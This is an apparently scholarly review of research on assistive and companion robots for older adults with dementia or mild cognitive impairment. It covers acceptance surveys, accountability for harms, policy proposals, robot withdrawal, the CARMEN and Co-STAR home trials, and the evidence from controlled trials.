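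The best numbers on what people would accept come from Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*. In June 2020 they emailed a survey to 2,434 volunteers in an online research group at Oregon Health & Science University. 1,082 people completed it, and the researchers analysed the 825 who lived in the community and had given their age, gender, education and any history of memory problems. Respondents were aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64. The researchers described robots that can hold conversations, showed pictures of two, ElliQ and GenieConnect, and asked respondents how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main support person letting them believe such a robot was human.

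| Answer | All respondents | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 43.6% | 35.7% | 48.9% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 25.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 21.9% | 24.5% | 20.2% |
| Very comfortable | 8.8% | 11.8% | 6.9% |

After adjustment for other characteristics, women were less comfortable than men. People who were highly confident with computers had about 2.2 times the odds of giving a more comfortable answer. About a quarter of respondents reported memory problems, and they were as comfortable as the rest. When asked whether a talking robot would make them feel less lonely, 68.7 percent of respondents said it definitely or probably would not. The most common subject in the optional comments was invasion of privacy, which 45 people raised.

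The survey does not show what people with dementia think, because the respondents did not have it. They were also 95 percent white, and 42 percent had at least a master's degree. Their answers have the same weakness as Irene's directive, because both depend on people predicting what they would later want. Several respondents said they could not predict this, and 16 expected that they would not care if they had dementia. The question also covered only the belief that a robot is human, so it does not show that respondents would have objected to the invoices. But if a family has no directive, the survey is a good reason not to assume that a relative would have agreed to a robot posing as a person.

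### Who answers for the burned hand

When a machine causes harm, the operator is to blame if they used it carelessly, and the manufacturer is to blame if a part was defective. But a robot that learns may do something that nobody programmed or chose, and the resulting difficulty of tracing a harm to anyone is called the responsibility gap. Kubota and colleagues give the example of a woman who loves baking, a caregiver who does not want her to use the oven, and a clinician who advises against desserts. Suppose the robot learns from all three and suggests a recipe, and the woman burns her hand making it. It is difficult to say who is responsible, because the programmer did not write the suggestion, the clinician's advice was about sugar, and the caregiver was out.

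Blame may then fall on the caregiver, who was nearest. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with little control over an autonomous system takes the blame for its actions, which protects the system and its maker. Proxy consent could make this worse, because a son who signed the form looks like the person who decided. Requiring a human to approve a robot's changes is a safeguard, but it could also make the problem worse. Andriella and colleagues note that it complicates accountability, because both the system and identifiable people have then shaped the decision.

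Some scholars would hold the robot responsible, while others reply that responsibility means nothing to a machine that cannot understand consequences. Kubota and colleagues reject blaming users and point to "responsible robotics", which places the duty on researchers and developers. Their organisations should identify the ethical problems a robot's use creates and assign people to resolve them. This is the most convincing option, because a developer cannot predict everything a learning robot will do but can foresee that some actions will be unsuitable for a person with impaired judgement, and can put the oven off limits. However, assigning staff to ethical problems does not compensate a person who is burned. Seven of the people Dosso and colleagues interviewed raised liability as a policy priority, and one care partner wanted legal rules that would hold the manufacturer accountable.

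### Four proposals and seventeen interviews

Kubota and colleagues end with four policy proposals: design with the community, affordable access, education for caregivers and clinicians, and support for the agency of people with dementia. A study by Dosso and colleagues provides a useful check on these proposals. They interviewed nine relatives who had cared for someone with dementia, six professionals and two people living with dementia. They also analysed 47 policy documents on robots, published between 2010 and April 2021 by organisations in countries belonging to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. These documents are about as old as the proposals.

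Participants in the study by Dosso and colleagues strongly supported designing robots with the community and wanted policy to be made the same way. One care partner complained of officials who consult patients only to "rubber stamp" a finished plan. Kubota and colleagues recommend interviews, family meetings and workshops, some of them remote so that people can take part from home. Neither group of researchers has solved the problem of how to involve people with late dementia. Dosso and colleagues excluded people with advanced impairment and acknowledge that more participants with dementia would have been valuable.

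Both groups worried about cost. Kubota and colleagues suggest cheaper materials, open-source designs that families could print and assemble, rental, and long-term care insurance. They also propose that health systems buy the robots, since insurers and other payers reward health systems for results such as fewer unplanned hospital visits. That could get robots to families who could not afford one, but the buyer would be an institution with its own reasons to want monitoring data, so the privacy terms would matter more.

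Clinicians advised the lab to follow its in-person teaching with a plain manual, or a printed code that links to one. Kubota and colleagues also cite advice to include people with dementia when a device is installed. These steps are sensible and fairly cheap, but if something went wrong, a company could use the training session to argue that it wasn't responsible.

Kubota and colleagues propose several ways to support the person's agency, including simple controls, advance directives, proxies, and a robot that offers a choice of activities. They concede that these are not foolproof. Choosing between a quiz and a song is a real choice for someone who has few left, but it does not let them refuse the robot altogether.

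The larger difference is over who should act. The interviewees mostly wanted governments and the health sector to make policy, with simple and consistent rules. One professional distrusted developers' motives because developers need to make money. A care partner asked of ethical codes, "whose ethics get to inform that code?" None of the four proposals would limit what a robot may record or establish who pays for harm, although elsewhere Kubota and colleagues mention calls for regulation to standardise consent. Most of what they propose depends on designers and health systems adopting it voluntarily.

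### Taking the robot away

Renting makes a robot affordable, but someone will eventually collect it. In 2022, Björling and Riek published a separate paper, *Designing for Exit*, about the end of a robot's stay. Andriella and colleagues count the end of a robot's life as the last of six phases of personalization, after design, data collection, modelling, interaction and evaluation.

Withdrawing a robot raises the consent problem again, because people agree to a study before they know how attached they will become. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) makes this argument about experiments that separate people from robots to test whether a bond exists. Separation hurts most in studies long enough to establish a bond, and consent given at enrolment cannot cover that hurt. The paper objects that researchers often treat collecting the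 equipment as routine administration, and calls for study designs to include exit procedures and debriefing from the start.

Someone must also decide what happens to the personal data a robot stores. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung (2024), in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, interviewed 13 robot owners in Japan. They did not study dementia, but Irene's son would recognize the owners' dilemmas. One woman planned for her robot to go back to its manufacturer after her death because it contained personal information. She did not want to erase its memory while she was alive because it held their shared history. A man who inherited his mother's aibo robot dog found that it misidentified him as her and approached him every day as if searching for her. He and his wife could not bear it and wiped its memory.

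Those owners could make such plans because they understood that they might lose the robot. Someone with dementia may forget a debriefing by the evening, and her family may have to choose each day between telling her that the robot is gone for good and saying that it is away for repair.

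## Training robots in people's homes, 2022 to 2026

After 2021 the lab worked mostly on robots for people with MCI, who can say for themselves whether they want one. In 2022, Kubota, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues, in *Cognitively Assistive Robots at Home*, described a robot that would lead compensatory cognitive training in the home for as long as a course at a clinic, usually eight weeks. They interviewed six clinical researchers who gave this training and three men with MCI, aged 73 to 77, who had completed it. The men, the first people with MCI the lab asked, were doubtful about the robot. Because of the pandemic, they saw the robots only on video.

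The clinicians expected people to use the robot perhaps several times a week. They wanted it to reward effort, since rewarding scores would be unfair to people with more impairment. They also wanted the training to carry over into daily life, for example by having someone practise on the grocery list they needed that week. The men thought such a robot would be most useful to people with severe impairment, either others their age or themselves later on. They were unsure how often they would use it, and were more excited by other uses, such as having it join a game.

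### Introducing the robot as a companion

Kubota and colleagues suggested that the men might have anosognosia. One had said that he had no cognitive problems and that "the methods I'm using now fully compensate". Kubota and colleagues may be right, but the paper reports no test for anosognosia. All three men had already taken the course that the robot was going to teach, so it may have taught this man methods that did make up for his memory problems.

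To overcome such reluctance, Kubota and colleagues suggested introducing the robot as a companion instead of as cognitive support, and giving people time to get used to it before the training starts. The adjustment period is harmless if the person knows what the robot is for. Introducing it as a companion is hard to reconcile with the ethical concerns they raise in the paper's discussion. There they warn that seeing the robot as a companion could lead to overreliance or isolation, and that making someone with anosognosia use a robot could infringe on their autonomy. Calling the robot a companion also gets around that person's objection, but less openly. They might agree to a companion without realising that it was recording how well they remembered things, and then they would not have given informed consent.

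Kubota and colleagues did not propose hiding the robot's purpose, and a study's consent form would state it. Concealment is a greater danger when a family buys a robot for a reluctant father. The interviews include an example of a more honest approach. One man had been trying to learn Spanish for a long time and thought practising with a robot could help, and he could agree to that without first agreeing that he was impaired.

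In *Get SMART*, Kubota, Pei and colleagues (2023) worked with two clinicians and five people with mild cognitive impairment on how a robot could help someone choose a goal and keep to it. A researcher sketched the participants' ideas as they talked. The team then built six of the resulting behaviours into its new tabletop robot, CARMEN (Cognitively Assistive Robot for Motivation and Neurorehabilitation), and showed videos of them to three of the five people with cognitive impairment. One participant, who rarely finished things, imagined looking forward to reporting a success: "My friend the robot is going to check up on me". One of the clinicians wanted people to learn the skills themselves and "not be dependent on the robot for anything really". These wishes conflict, because this participant would be motivated by expecting the robot to check up, and the robot leaves when the course ends.

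### How CARMEN runs a session

In *CARMEN* (2024), Bouzida, Kubota and colleagues described the finished robot and its first home trial. CARMEN has a screen for a face, motors that let it turn, lean and tilt its head, and a tablet that displays its words. In each session, CARMEN greets the person, introduces a strategy such as note taking, explains an activity for practising it, runs the activity, gives feedback, and then ends the session.

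CARMEN has three games and a breathing exercise. In the word game, the person types as many words from a list as they can remember, and in the colour game they repeat a sequence of colours. In the number game, they add the two most recent numbers, so if CARMEN says 3, 5 and 2, the answers are 8 and then 7. The difficulty or length of an activity can vary, and so can the strategies a person practises. A settings file lists the strategies in order, following the course taught in clinics. People move through a session at their own pace and can reread anything they missed.

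The team chose not to record audio or video in people's homes. People answer by touching the tablet, and CARMEN does most of its processing on its own computer, so it can work without the internet. Once a day it sends data to a remote supercomputer. According to Bouzida and colleagues, it collects data on how often and when someone uses the robot, how long sessions last, which activities they complete, how long those activities take, and their scores. This is far less intrusive than a camera, though the scores could still reveal a decline.

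### How much CARMEN adapted by itself

The CARMEN paper calls the training personalized in its title and says the robot collects data to adjust its behaviour and content for the next session. But it also says the project will "eventually" support learning and adaptation over time. In her 2023 dissertation, Kubota likewise wrote that a key feature of CARMEN "will be" a machine-learning algorithm that learns a person's preferences and abilities. In the same chapter, she also wrote, in the present tense, that the software chooses each day's activity and difficulty from the person's preferences and past performance.

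These accounts support at most a simple daily choice of activity and difficulty. Neither describes a working learning algorithm, and the trial results do not mention CARMEN changing the difficulty for anyone. The participants' comments suggest that they noticed little adaptation. One wished that CARMEN "could think a little bit for itself", and another said it would need a huge amount of data to be truly useful. The paper does describe some changes, but researchers made them between the two halves of the trial. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about the four risks that the lab described in 2021, since those came from robots that adapt.

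### One week each in six homes

The first people to have CARMEN at home were three clinicians, who kept it for a week. Two were neuropsychologists and one was a research associate, and all knew the training well. They disliked the robot's face being on all the time, so the team made the screen go black when CARMEN was idle. They thought one of the ten strategies, weighing costs and benefits, might be too hard to do with a robot, and the team removed it. They also wanted people to push themselves in the brainstorming exercise, so the team added a timer.

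Three people with MCI then each had the robot for a week. They were two men and a woman, all retired, with an average age of 70. Each signed a consent form and took a short quiz to check that they understood the study. A researcher phoned them halfway through the week. They had a workbook for the exercises and a guide to reconnecting the tablet.

The clinicians and two of the participants with MCI completed the course. The third, P3, finished five of the nine sessions and wrote on three pages of the workbook. The researchers had not known beforehand that P3 had Parkinson's disease, which they suspected made it difficult to use the tablet and write. On the System Usability Scale, the clinicians gave CARMEN an average of 74.16 out of 100 and the people with MCI gave it 66.67, close to the usual benchmark of 68. Scores from the people with MCI varied widely. P3 found the robot simple to operate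 but the exercises hard, and the researchers thought participants might have confused the two when answering.

Participants also rated their attitudes to robots before and after the week, on a scale of one to seven. "Personal" attitudes concern robots in one's own life, and "societal" attitudes concern robots' effect on the world.

| Attitude | People with MCI, before and after | Clinicians, before and after |
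|---|---|---|
| Personal, positive | 4.6 to 5.3 | 3.9 to 4.1 |
| Personal, negative | 2.3 to 1.7 | 4.4 to 4.1 |
| Societal, positive | 5.4 to 6.7 | 4.9 to 4.6 |
| Societal, negative | 3.9 to 4.3 | 5.3 to 5.3 |

The largest change in the table is the 1.3-point rise in positive societal attitudes, though Bouzida and colleagues call the societal changes less notable and emphasise that the people with MCI felt better about robots in their own lives. None of these changes means much with three people in a group. One enthusiastic participant could account for the whole rise from 4.6 to 5.3, which is about two points in total across the group.

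The interviews are more informative. P2 used the mindfulness exercise to get to sleep, and used a strategy called overlearning to memorise a Bible verse each week, which P2 "had not been even trying" to do before. Bouzida and colleagues conclude that participants became willing to try strategies they had written off as impossible. But all the paper's examples of everyday use come from P2, who was the most comfortable with technology and said about three quarters of the strategies were already familiar. P2 also wrote that the brainstorming exercise's time limit, which the clinicians had asked for, "made me anxious!" The clinicians knew the training and the condition but still misjudged what would help P2, and a robot could not have noticed the anxiety from a typed list of ideas.

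The trial had no control group and did not measure whether anyone's cognition improved. The participants with MCI filled in a questionnaire about their cognitive problems and use of strategies at the start, but the paper reports no second set of answers. There is evidence from clinics that compensatory training helps people with MCI and that the effects outlast the course. The trial showed, as intended, that a robot could run the course in a home for a week without a researcher present. Bouzida and colleagues planned to follow it with eight weeks in people's homes.

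### Hints, answers and language models

All three participants wanted CARMEN to do more. They expected it to understand speech and were confused when it did not reply, because the team had left its microphone unused. P3 struggled to invent acronyms and wanted CARMEN to offer words for each letter. In June 2024, Riek explained in UC San Diego's *Meet CARMEN, a Robot That Helps People with Mild Cognitive Impairment* why the team was reluctant to give more help. She said the user still had to do most of the work, so "the robot can only assist and not give too many ...". This makes sense for training meant to help people manage alone, but a few more hints might have been enough to keep P3 practising.

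A large language model could supply both the conversation and the hints. In 2024, Bouzida and colleagues thought it might be feasible to restrict one to the subject of the training, but they called such models untrustworthy and prone to inventing things. They feared that a robot would teach a strategy wrongly or say something offensive, and that people with MCI would be easier to manipulate. They also thought that such models might make users dependent on the robot sooner. One of their participants already saw little difference between CARMEN and his or her doctors, except that CARMEN ran on electricity. Someone with that much trust might not question bad advice. Their judgement about accuracy applied to the models of the time and dates quickly, but dependence remains a concern because a more accurate and fluent robot would be easier to depend on.

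The team said in 2024 that it planned for CARMEN to hold private conversations. In its 2025 study, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues instead invited seven people, six with MCI and one newly diagnosed with dementia, to write the robot's words themselves and program it alongside a researcher. The robot's cameras and microphones were off. Participants sketched faces for it, moved its body by hand to show a gesture, and arranged blocks on a screen to set what it said and did. For example, they decided how it should respond when someone had worked with it for a week without the results they expected.

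The sessions were planned for an hour, but most lasted at least an hour and a half because people wanted to try more. The participants, only one of whom had programmed before, gave the system an average usability score of 68.21. As with JESSIE's cards, a person decided what the robot would do, but here each participant needed a researcher's undivided attention.

### Co-STAR: a week with dementia

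Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, put a robot in the homes of nine people diagnosed with dementia, a diagnosis nobody in the CARMEN trial had. The nine participants were about 80 on average, and all had enough capacity to consent. The robot led cognitive stimulation therapy, in which people discuss familiar places, faces and sayings. The therapy invites opinions and memories more than correct answers, and trials have found that it improves cognition and quality of life. Relatives can deliver it at home, but in one large trial only 40 percent of pairs managed two sessions a week.

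Co-STAR is a small robot in a case with a microphone and a tablet. It showed pictures, asked about them and listened to the answers, using speech recognition adapted to people with dementia. The researchers had asked each participant about their jobs, travels and hobbies and worked these details into the sessions. They asked participants to do one 30-minute session a day for a week.

The nine participants completed 31 sessions, which Akinrintoyo and Salomons describe as about half the number they had asked for. Because some people did several in a day, participants used the robot on only 26 of the 63 possible days, or 41 percent. One man did eight sessions and another did none. Six of the nine did at least two in the week. That compares well with the trial of relatives, but it is easier to keep using a robot in its first week than through a long course of therapy.

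Relatives remained essential, and a caregiver's absence was the most common reason for a missed day (10 of 37), followed by technical failures (8) and loss of interest (7). Esther could not swipe to unlock the tablet. According to the paper, a family member sat in on 16 of the 31 sessions. This weakens the case for using the robot to spare caregivers, but it is reassuring about the risk that the robot would isolate people. When the robot asked Ray whether he had ever ridden a motorbike, he said yes, which astonished his daughter. But Esther lived alone, and she talked to the robot in the morning and sometimes before bed. She was among the four participants who asked to keep it longer. Georgia had consented to the study but misunderstood how soon the robot would leave, believing all along that she could have it for a month.

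The average usability score was 80.8, but only six people gave one, and their scores ranged from 40 to 100. The three who gave no score were the man who never used the robot, a man whose internet connection kept failing, and a woman who gave up because it was slow. Their scores would probably have lowered the average. Like the CARMEN trial, this one had no control group and did not measure cognition, so the paper's statement that the robot "benefited" people is based on what they and their families said.

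Several participants complained that the robot did not react to what they told it. The researchers had prepared everything it said before delivering the robot. Co-STAR therefore avoided the risk of a language model making things up in someone's home, but it also cannot show how serious that risk is.

### What the controlled trials have measured

There is still little evidence on robots that converse freely. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies published up to March 2026, including 24 of social robots. Eight of the 40 used language models or other generative AI, and none of those was an adequately large randomised trial against usual care. In one, a language model lengthened care home residents' average conversations from under three minutes to almost 54. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement,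 not benefit. The system was apparently virtual reality rather than a robot, since they mention that nobody had simulator sickness. Longer conversations may be a pleasure for a lonely resident, but they could also be the start of overreliance, and measuring their length does not show which.

The best cognitive result came from a robot called PIO, which led group sessions in South Korean day care centres for six weeks. In a randomised trial of 66 people with mild to moderate dementia, those who used it gained an average of 3.9 points on a 30-point screening test, while the others barely changed. Depression did not improve significantly. In another trial, memory training led by a robot did no better than usual care. None of the randomised results in the review had a low overall risk of bias. The most rigorous evidence concerned an automated online programme for 274 caregivers, which involved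 no robot and modestly reduced their depression and sense of burden after a month.

One trial in the review addresses the fear that a robot's benefits end when it is taken away. In a study of 103 people, researchers gave nursing home residents with dementia a companion robot named Kabochan and later removed it. Caregivers' distress over the residents' symptoms had fallen by week 16. After the robot was removed, the symptoms became more severe by week 24. Chan and colleagues see this as a sign that the robot had been helping. The trial does not show whether the residents missed the robot itself or the activity it had brought.

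Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used stricter criteria in *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults*, accepting only studies in which a robot delivered structured rehabilitation and the researchers measured thinking or physical function. Eleven studies qualified, six of them on cognition. The CARMEN trial would not have qualified because it measured usability and attitudes. The closest study to it was a South Korean trial of four weeks of robot training at home, which randomised 46 people with MCI. Akinrintoyo and Salomons report that the training improved working memory and reduced anxiety. The trial had no long-term follow-up and tested a different robot and programme, so it makes CARMEN's approach more plausible but does not show that CARMEN works.

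Xu and colleagues found too little evidence to compare the robots' effectiveness. They also found that several studies either did not report adverse events or did not separate those caused by the robot from other medical problems. They want future trials to record falls, pain, fatigue, near misses and people who drop out because of the robot. Their list does not include distress when the robot leaves or time spent with it instead of with other people, both of which Kubota and colleagues had warned about in 2021.
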